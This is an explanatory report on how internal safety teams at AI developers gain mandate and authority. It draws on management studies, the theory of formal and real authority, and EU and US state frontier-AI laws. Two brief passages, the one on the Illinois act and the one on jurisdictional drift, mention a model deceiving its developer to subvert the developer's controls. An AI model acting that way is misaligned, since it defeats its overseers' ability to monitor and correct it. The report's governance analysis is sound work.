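# How new safety teams inside AI developers gain a mandate and authority

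## What an internal safety team is and what authority it can have

An internal safety team is a group at an AI developer that works to find, assess or reduce the harm the developer's own models could do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that train the most capable models, each have several. Some study how people could keep control of systems more capable than today's. Others test whether a new model could help a novice make a pathogen or break into a computer network, and others build the filters that stop customers from using it that way. Most safety teams are only a few years old, and their employers have already renamed, merged or dissolved some of them.

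Internal safety teams examine the models from which their employers earn revenue. Risk departments in banks and safety officers in chemical plants face a similar conflict of interest, but they can rely on decades of regulation and professional custom. A new team at an AI developer starts with much less, often just a name, a leader and a loosely worded task. The management scholars Kunisch, Müller-Stewens and Campbell call this first period of a corporate function the launch stage, and they use the term "opportunity trap" for a new function's tendency to act before it has the expertise and support it needs.

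### From training run to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. New York and California use the amount of computation spent on training as a measurable proxy. Both states set the threshold at more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later rounds of training as well as the original run, according to the law firm Cooley's comparison of the two statutes, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

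Those rounds come in a fairly regular order. In pretraining, which can take months on a large cluster of chips, the model learns to predict text and other data. In post-training, staff train it further, partly by rewarding good outputs (reinforcement learning), so that it follows instructions, completes tasks and refuses some requests. Employees then start using the model at work, for instance to write code, often well before the public hears of it. The developer tends to release the model in steps, first to outside testers, then to selected customers, then to everyone. Afterwards, the developer monitors how people use the model and can restrict or withdraw it.

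A safety team can intervene at any of these stages, but changing course gets harder as development proceeds. Before training starts, it is fairly easy to change the data or the security plan. During training, the team can test saved intermediate versions. Just before release, the product group has probably promised customers a date, and someone can calculate what each week of delay will cost. After release, the team can still tighten filters, but nobody can recall a model once the developer has published its weights (the numbers that make it work).

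Outsiders see less of internal use than of any other stage, but a model with access to the developer's own systems can do damage before it has any customers. Reportable incidents under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) include a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

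### Four kinds of team

People inside and outside the companies use "the safety team" for groups with quite different jobs.

Safety research teams try to develop new methods, such as ways to read a model's internal workings or to supervise a system that outperforms its supervisors. They produce papers and techniques, and they need computing power and time. They can do good work without any say over releases, but someone else then has to adopt what they find.

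Teams that test for dangerous capabilities, such as OpenAI's Preparedness team, assess what a particular model can do in areas like biology, hacking or acting on its own. Because their results feed directly into a decision, these teams need to get the model early enough and in a version close to the one customers will use.

Product safeguards teams train models to refuse harmful requests, build and run classifiers that screen requests and answers, and monitor accounts for misuse. Of the safety teams, they work closest to the product group, and they share many of its deadlines.

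Finally, a few companies have teams that review other teams' safety claims. If a testing team concludes that a model cannot help an amateur make a weapon, the reviewers try to show that the conclusion is wrong, for example by arguing that the testers did not push the model hard enough. Anthropic's stress-testing team does this kind of work. Such reviewers need access to the other teams' evidence and a manager who will not suffer for their findings.

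Small teams often do more than one of these jobs. A team that builds a safeguard and then certifies that it works deserves particular scrutiny.

### A ladder of authority

Teams differ just as much in what they are allowed to do about their findings. Their possible rights can be roughly ranked from weakest to strongest.

| Right | What the team may do | What the research and product groups may still do |
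|---|---|---|
| To advise | Give an opinion when it has one | Ignore the opinion, or decide before it arrives |
| To be consulted | Demand a hearing before the decision | Hear the team out and decide otherwise |
| To sign off | Withhold approval at a fixed point, such as a release review | Appeal to a senior executive, or go ahead with work that needs no approval |
| To stop | Halt training, internal use or release on its own initiative | Appeal, while the work stands still |
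| To control money and computing power | Decide which projects get staff, budget and chips | Bargain for a share |

A team that must sign off on a release can block it by withholding approval, which gives the team a narrow right to stop work. But a training run that starts behaving oddly between reviews may not need anyone's approval to continue, and then only a team with a general right to stop work can halt it.

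The strength of any such right also depends on how hard it is to override. If the chief executive can reverse a stop in a private conversation, the team has something closer to a right to be consulted. The right is stronger when a reversal requires written reasons that go to the board. The ladder is also not a strict ranking, since a research team can control a large computing budget and have no say in releases.

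### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their theory, information links the two.

Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent who works under her. They face several projects that look alike from the outside, at least one of which would be very bad. Each can spend effort to learn what the projects are worth; the principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. An informed principal picks her favorite project, which is worth B to her. An uninformed principal does not dare to choose blind, and she does better on average by accepting what an informed agent proposes. With probability α the agent's favorite is also hers. Leaving aside the cost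 of her effort, she can therefore expect:

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

The first term covers cases in which the principal actually decides, and the second covers cases in which she approves a choice the agent has made. She has the same formal authority in both.

Suppose that a safety team holds a written veto over releases, while the product group runs most of the tests and writes the report. In this invented example, the team has enough people to do its own testing on one release in five (E = 0.2). The product group always knows its model (e = 1), and its preferred decision matches the team's in three cases out of four (α = 0.75). The team gets the decision it would have wanted in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80% of cases, but it has real authority in only the 20% that it tests itself. Doubling its testing capacity raises the 80% to 85%. Bringing the product group's judgment closer to the team's instead,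 so that α reaches 0.9, raises it to 92%.

By these figures, a shared view of what counts as dangerous is worth more than a second testing crew. But the calculation gives every release equal weight, while a safety team exists largely for the rare release that is unlike the others, which may also be the one the product group most wants to ship.

Aghion and Tirole's model also depends on the assumption that a principal who knows nothing accepts the agent's proposal. A safety team could refuse instead, and a rule that no AI model ships without complete test results would give the product group a strong reason to supply them. But a new team that keeps refusing for lack of information may lose the little goodwill it has earned. Aghion and Tirole also list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority toward subordinates, and a safety team with a dozen staff and a release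 due within days faces both.

A safety team can also have real authority without formal authority. If executives have learned to rely on the team's test results, its advice may settle a decision that it has no formal right to make.

### The three lines model

Banks and many other large companies divide risk work using the three lines model. The first line is the people who run an activity and are responsible for its risks. The second line is the specialists in risk and compliance who support, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board of directors rather than to management.

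Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, applied the scheme to AI developers in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). The first line is the researchers and product developers who build models, and their managers. A risk management team leads the second line, alongside legal, compliance, policy and ethics staff. The third line is an internal audit function. Schuett argues that this division would expose risks that nobody covers and help boards oversee management. In a later article, *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, he concedes that audit adds friction and that senior management can capture the audit function.

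The four kinds of safety team fit this scheme imperfectly. A safeguards team belongs mostly to the first line, because it builds part of the product. Capability testers resemble a second line only if they report to someone who does not also run research or product development. Reviewers of safety claims do something close to audit, but they lack the independence that defines the third line as long as they answer to management. Safety research has no obvious place in the scheme, which was designed for companies that already knew how to measure their risks.

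### Where a mandate comes from

A team's mandate is what its employer has told it to do and what other groups accept as its responsibility. A mandate can come from four sources.

A safety team can get authority most quickly through an executive's decision. A chief executive can create and fund a team within a day, but the same person or a successor can dissolve or defund it about as fast. A board resolution is more durable because it can outlast a change of chief executive, but directors can defend a team only if they hear about its disputes. A developer can also write the team's role into a published safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These frameworks state which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Publication lets outsiders compare the company's conduct with its promises,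 though the company can still revise those promises.

Law is the only one of the four that the company cannot change by itself, but so far it contains little about safety teams specifically.

### What European and American law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most advanced ones. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to meet these duties, and its Safety and Security chapter covers the extra ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the chapter requires signatories to clearly assign oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance roles within their governance structures. They must also provide adequate resources, maintain a strong risk culture and protect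 whistleblowers.

Commitment 8 of the chapter sets this out in a structure that closely resembles the three lines model with a board above it. It gives oversight of risk management to the board or another independent body, and ownership to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as a head of research. It recommends that support and monitoring go to an executive who does not also run research or product development. Assurance means that people inside the company, and outside it where appropriate, tell the board whether the whole process is adequate. Management must give the people in these roles resources including staff, money, access to information and computing power, which is close to what Aghion and Tirole's theory would suggest a team needs to turn formal authority into real authority.

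The chapter does not give a safety team the right to stop development or release. Under Commitment 4, signatories proceed with development and release only if they have judged the risks acceptable. This binds the company but does not specify who inside it makes the judgment. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later, with a further year's grace for models already on the market.

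Three US states have passed laws on frontier developers, and as of October 2026 only California's is in force. All three laws place their main governance duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, with its central duties in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, its internal governance practices for implementing it. The framework must also cover how the developer reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. SB 53 also protects certain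 employees who disclose such risks and, according to Cooley, requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

That section doesn't require a developer to have a safety team, a responsible officer or anyone with the right to stop a release. A developer whose chief executive alone reviewed the test results could apparently comply by saying so. But developers must comply with their own frameworks, so if a framework says that a named officer must approve each release, releasing without that approval breaks the law while the requirement remains in place. A developer that removes the requirement must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The duty to comply may also persuade cautious lawyers to keep such requirements out of the framework.

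New York came closer to requiring a person in charge. The original version of its RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, required developers to designate senior compliance personnel, hire an outside auditor every year and hold back any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Cooley, the amendment of March 27, 2026 removed all three duties, along with the section protecting employees who report safety concerns. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now contains California's list almost word for word, including internal governance practices and review before release or extensive internal use. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

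Illinois adopted part of what New York gave up. SB 315 passed the state's House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and the governor signed it on July 6, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later. Its framework provisions repeat California's, but it adds an annual independent audit, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois alone requires among the three states.

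Among other things, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementing the law's requirements. "Empowerment" is the closest any of the three laws comes to real authority. An auditor who took the word seriously would have to find out whether the person in charge can change a decision, and include the answer in a report that the developer publishes with redactions.

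The Illinois rules on internal reports cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as members of a safety team. A large developer must let these employees report dangers anonymously, update each of them monthly on what it has done, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Officers and directors do not receive reports in which they are accused. The quarterly sharing gives a safety team a legal way to reach the board when a middle manager does not pass on its warnings.

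It is uncertain how long the state laws will last in their current form. Cooley reported in March 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI legislation.

### Five points of comparison

Frameworks and statutes describe authority on paper. To judge how much of it a team has in practice, and how it came by it, an observer has to look at five things:

- Mandate: what task the team received and from whom, and whether the research and product groups recognize it.
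- Staff and resources: how many people the team has and with what skills, and how much money, computing power and early access to models it can count on.
- Trust: whether the groups that build and ship models share information with the team before they have to, and act on its findings without an order from above.
- Timing of action: when the team first tried to change a decision, and whether it had the expertise and the allies to do so by then.
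- Decision rights: how far up the ladder the team's formal authority reaches, who can override it, and whether the team has ever used it against a release that the company wanted.

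## What studies of new corporate functions have found

Management researchers have studied how new corporate functions gain or lose influence. Corporate functions are headquarters units, such as human resources, IT, legal and purchasing, that serve or control several business divisions. A new compliance department has little in common technically with an AI safety team, but both have to change the work of people who previously managed without them.

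### Forty function heads and four stages

The ideas of a launch stage and an opportunity trap come from *The Value Traps Facing Corporate Functions*, a study by Sven Kunisch, Günter Müller-Stewens and Andrew Campbell. They interviewed the heads of 40 corporate functions at 30 large companies in the UK, Switzerland and Germany, including Allianz, Siemens and UBS. They asked how each function had developed, how its head set its strategy and what the head had changed. They also drew on a couple of detailed case studies and long consulting experience.

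*Why Corporate Functions Stumble* (2014), a Harvard Business Review article by Kunisch, Müller-Stewens and Campbell, draws on interviews and a survey of 761 of the largest corporations in North America and Europe. In the survey, the number of functions had apparently grown at about a third of the companies between 2007 and 2010. Leaders at three out of four companies believed that their functions had gained influence, but complaints about the functions' performance were also increasing. The article's explanation for these complaints rests mostly on the interviews.

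According to that explanation, a function passes through four stages, and each has a typical mistake.

| Stage | Situation of the function | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Vague mandate, incomplete skills, untested relations with the divisions | Opportunity trap: acting before expertise and support are in place |
| Growth | Early success, more staff, less attention from top management | Ambition trap: adding activities that the divisions do not find useful |
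| Maturity | Stable mandate, rich resources, standard procedures | Best practice trap: copying other companies' departments instead of serving its own divisions |
| Decline | Shrinking or changing demand for its work | Redefinition trap: clinging to old work, or inventing new work to survive |

The sponsor, the executive who created the function, matters most at the launch stage, when he or she makes sure that top management pays attention to it. Once the function has had some success, its head often takes over as sponsor and starts looking for ways to expand it. One manager complained of the "unbelievable appetite" of such functions.

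### How a launch goes wrong

Senior managers launch a new corporate function when they see a need among the divisions. They may want the divisions to share knowledge, or want extra controls to reduce the risk of mistakes. Functions that provide such controls are the closest this research comes to an AI safety team. The managers write a mandate that states the need but usually not how to meet it, and they ask the new head to study the situation and propose a plan. In *The Value Traps Facing Corporate Functions*, a corporate HR manager recalls a new chief executive who knew that he wanted an HR function, and a management board that could not say what the function should do. The head of a new real estate function at an international insurer said he could not yet know exactly what he wanted to do, because nobody had done it before.

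New functions are also difficult to staff. Managers who move over from elsewhere in the company know how it works but lack the new expertise. The study's example is someone from compensation and benefits who joins a new talent management function. Outsiders bring the expertise but do not know the company well enough to get things done. An AI developer would face this choice if it needed someone to judge whether a model could help make a pathogen. Its own engineers know how to run the model but have never worked with pathogens, while a biologist from a government laboratory may not know at which meeting the company decides whether to release a model.

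A company's divisions may not be committed to a new function's mandate, or may have their own idea of how to work with the function. Its head needs their cooperation before there is a track record to earn it. The executives who created the function also want evidence that they were right to create it.

Under this pressure, the head starts projects too soon. Staff who are inexperienced and unsure of their task then create work for the divisions more than they help them. The divisions begin to mistrust the function, and its staff conclude that the divisions are resisting change or questioning whether the function should exist. Each side then has a reason to avoid the other, so the function gets less of the information it needs to improve. Kunisch, Müller-Stewens and Campbell report that some functions never recover.

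### What the authors advise

Kunisch and colleagues give different advice for each stage. They emphasize focus at launch, planning and review in the second stage, and relationships and monitoring in the third. For a new safety team, focus might mean testing well for one or two dangers that its staff understand, and declining for now to judge whether a model is safe in general. This would also give the product group a short list of things to expect from the team.

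Campbell, Kunisch and Müller-Stewens (2012) give some of the more detailed advice, which is for chief executives and applies to functions of any age. They surveyed more than 50 function heads at leading European companies, and fewer than one in ten felt they had received enough guidance on how to contribute to the company's strategy. Many had performance targets only for single projects, such as introducing a training program. Few companies asked their divisions whether the function as a whole was useful to them.

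In *Are CEOs Getting the Best From Corporate Functions?*, the three authors recommend four changes:

- The chief executive defines three to seven main ways in which headquarters should add value, and each function works out its part in them.
- The chief executive reviews each function's strategy every year, as companies already do for their divisions.
- Headquarters keeps a table of all major initiatives that shows who leads each one and which divisions it affects. Unilever used such a table to postpone projects that lacked resources.
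- The company manages services, such as IT support, separately from policies and controls.

In a later comment on the article, Campbell conceded that companies struggle to make the annual reviews work well. Such a review could also weaken a safety team. Under the article's proposal, division heads would use the reviews to nudge functions toward better performance, and a head of product might well regard fewer objections as better performance.

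Separating services from controls fits safety teams better. A team that builds filters for the product group needs to be quick and obliging. The people who decide whether those filters are good enough need some distance from the product group, which will be hard to keep if they report to the filter builders' manager.

### A mandate that several units wrote together

Kunisch, Müller-Stewens and Campbell describe a launch stage in which top management hands over a vague mandate and the function's head has to make it precise. Alfoldi, McGaughey and Clegg (2017), in *Firm Bosses or Helpful Neighbours?*, found that many more people take part in defining the mandate. They followed a single mandate at the consumer goods company Unilever from 1997 to 2007 and conducted 35 interviews with 30 managers, mostly in Hungary, Croatia and Slovenia.

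In 1997 Unilever's headquarters made its Hungarian subsidiary responsible for the company's business in seven other countries in the region. Headquarters wrote no charter for this role. It set a financial target and left the rest to the subsidiary, which ran the seven countries as a separate business with almost no connection to its own operations. The vague mandate caused hardly any trouble in these first years.

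Problems began in 1999, when headquarters moved five of the countries to Unilever Romania and the Hungarian board merged the remaining two, Croatia and Slovenia, into its own departments. Hungarian managers now had to decide what their responsibility for colleagues in those two countries involved. Managers in marketing took it to mean control and expected both countries to adopt their plans, while those in trade marketing, which deals with retailers, took it to mean helping when asked.

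An AI safety team could go through a similar sequence. As long as the team does research on its own, the product group has no reason to dispute its mandate. The dispute starts when the team first asks for two weeks of testing before a release, and nobody can predict the outcome from the earlier lack of conflict.

Views of the mandate also differed by seniority. The Hungarian directors thought it was clear. Junior staff rarely dealt with the other countries and did not worry about it. The middle managers, who had to work across borders every week, were often unsure what they were responsible for, and this strained their relations with colleagues. An executive at an AI developer who announces a safety team may likewise believe its task is clear, while the person who has to negotiate with engineers for access to an unfinished model finds it unclear.

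Formal authority did not settle who had influence either. One Hungarian middle manager formally had full authority over the Croatian and Slovenian plans, but when conflicts arose, the directors asked the manager to be sensitive toward the Croatians and not to interfere. Other Hungarians had influence well beyond their formal rights because colleagues respected their expertise, contacts or results. Aghion and Tirole described this gap between formal and real authority, and in the manager's case, superiors helped create it.

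Both ways of interpreting the mandate caused problems. In 2001 the Hungarians insisted on selling basic versions of two cleaning products, Domestos and Cif, in Slovenia because they had sold well in Hungary. Slovenian managers objected that their customers would want the more sophisticated versions available in neighboring Italy and Austria. The launch failed, and Unilever permanently lost sales and market share. After such conflicts, the Hungarian marketing managers gradually stopped enforcing compliance. But the looser approach in trade marketing left Croatia and Slovenia behind on standards and innovations for long periods.

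Alfoldi and colleagues studied one company, had little access to its headquarters and relied partly on people's memories of events. Disputes over cleaning products are also easier to settle than disputes over dangerous models. Slovenian shoppers soon showed who had been right, but if a safety team blocks a release, nobody sees whether the model would have caused harm, and the product group can go on believing that it was safe.

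### A mandate that shrank

Unilever's mandate came from headquarters, but other functions owe their existence partly to outsiders. Augustine (2021), in *We're Not Like Those Crazy Hippies*, studied what became of one such mandate. From the late 1990s, North American students and campaign groups pressed universities to appoint sustainability managers. Their idea of sustainability gave social justice as much weight as the environment. Dartmouth College and Oregon State University hired the first sustainability coordinators in 2004, and by 2016 higher education in the United States and Canada had an estimated 2,000 sustainability professionals.

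The first university sustainability managers had little idea what to do all day. They started calling each other, founded a professional association in 2005 and then drew up a rating system called STARS. It listed the tasks a university should take on, and so what a sustainability manager should work on. The first draft closely followed the wishes of campaigners and included pay equity, faculty diversity and benefits for same-sex partners. Hundreds of sustainability managers commented anonymously on the drafts over several rounds.

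Augustine analyzed all 1,347 comments and traced what happened to the 122 proposed indicators. The managers eliminated 63% of the indicators on social responsibility and community engagement, and between 17% and 26% of those in the other three categories (operations, governance and finance, and education and research).

Augustine found that managers justified their choice of tasks in two ways. Some feared that trustees and administrators would see certain tasks as partisan, so they adjusted the list to suit the internal politics of their own campuses. Others wanted to keep only what they could measure against a standard, and dropped what seemed to depend on values. One of this second group called diversity "a computational swamp". Augustine calls the result jurisdictional drift, meaning that the group's actual tasks moved away from the purpose that had justified creating it.

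In 29 interviews, Augustine found that the managers were strongly committed to the movement's goals, and many had made personal or financial sacrifices to do the work. She found no sign that trustees or other departments had objected to the tasks. The managers had censored themselves because they expected objections. Years later, when students demanded that universities sell their investments in fossil fuel companies, some managers supported the campaign covertly because finance was largely outside the job they had defined for themselves.

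AI safety teams have similar reasons to drift. Many of their members joined because of dangers that are hard to measure, such as a model that deceives its developer. But a score on a virology test is easier to defend in a meeting, so a team that wants to look objective may gradually spend most of its time on such scores. Measurement also has advantages. More than 400 colleges and universities were using STARS by 2016, and a vague appeal to values probably wouldn't have spread as widely, although Augustine's data can't show whether the broader list would have failed.

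Her later study with two colleagues gives a more favorable picture of cooperation between people in the same new job. In *Have You Tried This?*, Choi, Augustine and King (2023) argue that collective action across organizations can make an ambiguous moral mandate concrete and give people tools to carry it out. Safety teams at competing developers could help each other with shared tests, but they could also agree to leave out the same things.

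### How much freedom a new role needs

The sustainability managers in Augustine's study worked together across universities to define their job. *Shaping and Being Shaped*, by Sukhbir Sandhu and Carol Kulik, examines how much freedom an employer gives one person to define it. Sandhu and Kulik interviewed sustainability managers in 21 organizations in India and Australia and found three arrangements, which they summarize for LSE Business Review.

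In the first situation, called prospecting, the organization has made little formal commitment. The manager has no blueprint to follow but also has few resources and little discretion, struggles to explain the job to colleagues, and keeps asking for attention. In the second, orchestrating, headquarters has formalized everything. The program has resources, but other departments resist it as one more corporate imposition, and the manager can only start projects that fit the official agenda. In the third, championing, senior leaders make a broad commitment and leave the manager free to decide the details. Managers work with other departments, which then treat the initiatives as part of their own routine.

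Sandhu and Kulik found that growth tends to move an organization from the first arrangement to the second, because larger programs need standard procedures. Organizations reached the third only when managers pushed for it and the organization was mature enough to respond.

Sandhu and Kulik suggest temporary "structural overlays" for organizations in a hurry. An employer can give a new manager who has too little structure the resources, authority and a clear aim for one project, or exempt a project from the usual rules if it has imposed too much structure. An AI developer could use the first kind of overlay to give a new safety team a stop right for a single danger, such as help with biological weapons, before the rest of its mandate is settled.

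For *Organizational structure from interaction* (2019), Soderstrom and Weber spent 18 months collecting data at a large biomedical company that wanted to become more sustainable. Some issues became a firm part of the company's structures and procedures, while others faltered. They trace the difference to the quality of particular interactions between employees. Two safety teams with identical charters could also fare differently because of the quality of such interactions.

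### Reasons to doubt the opportunity trap

The opportunity trap is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Kunisch, Müller-Stewens and Campbell interviewed the heads of functions, who readily recalled poor performance but often dated it to before their own appointment. New heads have an interest in describing their predecessors as hasty. The interviewees also led functions that still existed, so the sample may include too few that moved too slowly, achieved nothing and disappeared.

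The study gives no failure rate for new functions and does not compare those that acted early with those that waited. Older research covers another kind of new unit, the divisions that companies created to develop new businesses. *Managing the Internal Corporate Venturing Process*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, cites work by Norman Fast showing that many of these divisions were short-lived and most of the others changed dramatically, often because corporate strategy or their own political position had shifted. This suggests that a new unit may fail because it loses its sponsor, even if it is patient and careful.

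A division's hostility may also be the cause of a bad first project rather than its result. A division that is hostile from the beginning can withhold information, and the new function's first project will then go badly however well the function has prepared. The division's managers would remember a clumsy intervention while the function's staff would remember sabotage, so interviews with only one side cannot show which explanation is right.

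The most serious problem with comparing these corporate functions to AI safety teams is that success means something different for each. The paper states that the main aim of corporate functions is to help the divisions raise their performance. On this view, a division's complaint is evidence that the function is doing something wrong. But a safety team works partly for people outside the company and may serve them best by delaying a product that the division badly wants to ship, just as a bank's risk managers may have to refuse a profitable trade.

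The divisions' opinion is still relevant. Complaints that a test takes three weeks because nobody automated it, or that the team changed its criteria the day before a release, are worth hearing from anyone. A reviewer learns very little from a complaint that the team's finding was inconvenient. If a developer judged its safety team by asking the product group whether it was satisfied, it would mix the two kinds of complaint together.

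### Acting too early or too late

The main argument for waiting is that early mistakes damage a new team's credibility. People in the divisions have only its first few interventions to judge it by. If the team delays a harmless model because of a faulty test, the product group has a grievance and a good argument for ignoring the next warning. In the failed launch in Slovenia, a unit with formal authority misjudged the situation and overruled people who understood it better.

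But waiting also has risks, and they may fall on people outside the safety team. The company can release a dangerous model while the team is still hiring. The product group also gets used to a release process in which the team has no part. A team that avoids conflict by staying out of the way can also be misled by the lack of it. Unilever's Hungarian managers had years without conflict and learned nothing from them about what their mandate meant. The sustainability managers gave up tasks to avoid objections, though Augustine found no evidence that anyone had objected.

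An invented example can show how the two kinds of drawback compare. Suppose a safety team has six people and its employer releases three models in a year. Three members test each new model and the other three improve the tests. The tests wrongly flag 40% of safe models at the first release, 20% at the second and 10% at the third. They correctly flag 80% of dangerous models throughout, and one model in ten is dangerous.

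Out of 100 first releases, 10 would then be dangerous, and the tests would flag 8 of those along with 36 of the 90 safe ones. A product manager who dismissed every alarm at this point would be right 36 times out of 44. By the third release the tests have improved, but they still raise 9 false alarms for every 8 true ones.

Suppose also that management blocks any release the team flags until it discovers that an alarm was false, and then ignores the team for good. The team can start raising alarms at the first, second or third release. The table shows how many dangerous releases 100 such teams would stop on average, first under these assumptions and then with one assumption changed at a time.

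| Assumptions | Start at first release | Start at second release | Start at third release |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described, one year | 17 | 15 | 8 |
| A second year follows, with three releases and 10% false alarms | 28 | 31 | 28 |
| The share of dangerous models rises from 2% to 5% to 20%, one year | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Management forgives false alarms, one year | 24 | 16 | 8 |

The 17 in the first row is the total number of dangerous models that the 100 teams stop over three releases. They stop 8 at the first release, where 36 teams lose their influence because of false alarms. The remaining 64 teams stop about 5 at the second release. About 12 more teams lose their influence there, and the remaining 52 stop about 4 at the third.

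Over a single year with constant danger, starting at once does best even under this harsh rule, because a team that stays silent is certain to miss the first releases. But more than half of the early starters lose their influence by the end of the year, compared with 9% of teams that wait for the third release. When a second year follows, starting at the second release does best. The early start does worst if later models are more dangerous, because the team uses up its credibility on the models least likely to do harm. Danger could plausibly rise this way at a company whose models keep getting more capable, though the team would not know the percentages in advance.

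The example leaves out that a silent team would probably improve its tests more slowly, because disputes with engineers are one way to find out what is wrong with a test. It also counts every dangerous release equally, although a single catastrophic one early in the year would change the ranking. And it assumes that management can tell true alarms from false ones afterwards. If a blocked model stays blocked, nobody may find out whether the alarm was correct, and the product group may treat correct alarms as mistakes.

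A real team can also do more than stay silent or block a release. It can repeat a suspicious test before telling anyone, warn the product group and say how often the test is wrong, or ask for the right to stop a release only over the one danger it measures best. But a team that starts early also depends on how management reacts to mistakes, which it does not control. In the example, forgiveness raises the early starters' first-year total from 17 to 24. A sponsor has some control over that reaction, and could get the head of product to agree before the first release on how many false alarms the company will tolerate.

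## How risk managers, laboratory safety officers and security reviewers gained influence

Risk managers, laboratory safety officers and security reviewers have to restrain the people they work with as well as help them. This makes them more like an AI safety team than human resources and purchasing departments, which mainly help a company's divisions. Researchers spent years studying risk managers at two British banks and safety officers at an American university, and Microsoft published its own account of how its security staff came to review software before release. The most successful risk managers gained influence by producing reports and forecasts that executives started using. The safety officers gained it by doing menial work in laboratories, and Microsoft's reviewers gained it through a compulsory check.

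### Two banks with equal risk departments on paper

A bank's risk managers estimate how much it could lose on its loans, trades and other business, and try to persuade the staff responsible to keep the losses tolerable. *How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013) compares the risk groups of two British banks, which it calls Saxon and Anglo. The two groups had the same influence in theory, but in practice Saxon's risk managers took part in critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside their areas of expertise.

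The same three researchers describe their five years of fieldwork in the article *How do risk managers become influential?* (2014). They watched how risk managers kept up personal contacts with decision makers, and how they adopted, used and reworked tools, which the researchers call toolmaking. A tool can be as plain as a regular report. Accounting researchers had mostly explained experts' influence by their place in the organization and their personal connections. Hall, Mikes and Millo add that experts compete for busy managers' attention, and that a good tool helps them win it.

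Saxon's tools included quarterly risk reports. A working paper from Harvard Business School and the London School of Economics has more detail on what is probably the same bank, and CBS News' *How Box-Tickers Can Become C-Level Strategists* summarizes it. The paper follows one risk manager over about a decade. She started as a "box-ticker", someone who collects knowledge and passes it between people. Later she distributed 10,000 booklets that presented her department's view of risk as one for the whole bank. The chief risk director also introduced scenario planning and an Early Warning System.

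Executives then began to use these tools for their own purposes, such as judging division heads at quarterly business reviews. A division head with good results might now have to explain the warning signs that appeared alongside those results, in front of the people assessing his performance. This could affect his decisions even if the risk managers had no veto.

According to CBS News, the researchers set two conditions for such a change of role. The tools must be connected to something top management already cares about, as the quarterly review was, and the experts must keep helping to interpret the results, including in the meetings where executives decide. Otherwise a warning is treated as just another number, and anyone who dislikes it can interpret it as they choose.

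### Why Anglo's risk managers had less influence

Mikes and colleagues attribute the difference between the banks to four skills. Trailblazing means looking inside and outside the bank for important issues to which a risk manager could contribute. Toolmaking, in the narrower sense used here, means building tools that spread the experts' knowledge. Teamwork means taking in business managers' ideas about a tool while keeping control of its design and use. Translation means making sure everyone can understand the findings.

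Saxon's risk managers were strong in trailblazing, toolmaking, teamwork and translation, while Anglo's were strong in only some of these. MTP's *How experts gain influence* (2013), a training firm's review of the article, describes two partial combinations. Experts who are good at trailblazing and toolmaking become "technical champions". Those who combine trailblazing with teamwork and translation become "business partners", whom decision makers listen to but who build no lasting tools. Both types can be effective. According to MTP, Anglo's risk staff had less influence because their efforts were divided and uncoordinated.

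A safety team can easily divide in the same way. One group builds sophisticated tests whose results only specialists can understand, while another gives sensible advice in product meetings but has no test results of its own. Even if both groups do their jobs well, executives may never see a test result that changes their minds.

MTP argues that the banks' invented names make the example less credible. This is fair, but banks would be unlikely to have admitted researchers for five years without anonymity. A more serious limitation is that the comparison covers only two banks and explains their risk managers' influence without establishing that Saxon lost less money because it listened to its risk managers.

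### Influence and actual risk

Larger studies of banks have produced conflicting evidence on whether stronger risk departments reduce risk. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) built an index of the strength of risk management at the 74 largest listed bank holding companies in the United States. Banks that scored high in 2006, just before the financial crisis, held fewer private-label mortgage-backed securities (those without a government-sponsored guarantor) and were less active in trading off-balance-sheet derivatives. Strong risk managers may have restrained these banks, but cautious executives could also have both hired strong risk managers and avoided mortgage securities.

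*The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (Dobbin, 2016) describes how many banks appointed chief risk officers around the turn of the century in response to new regulation, and how those banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives then soared. Dobbin argues that risk experts chose compliance strategies that would help them secure a place in the management of shareholder value. They gained standing in their companies, but the danger they were supposed to limit grew.

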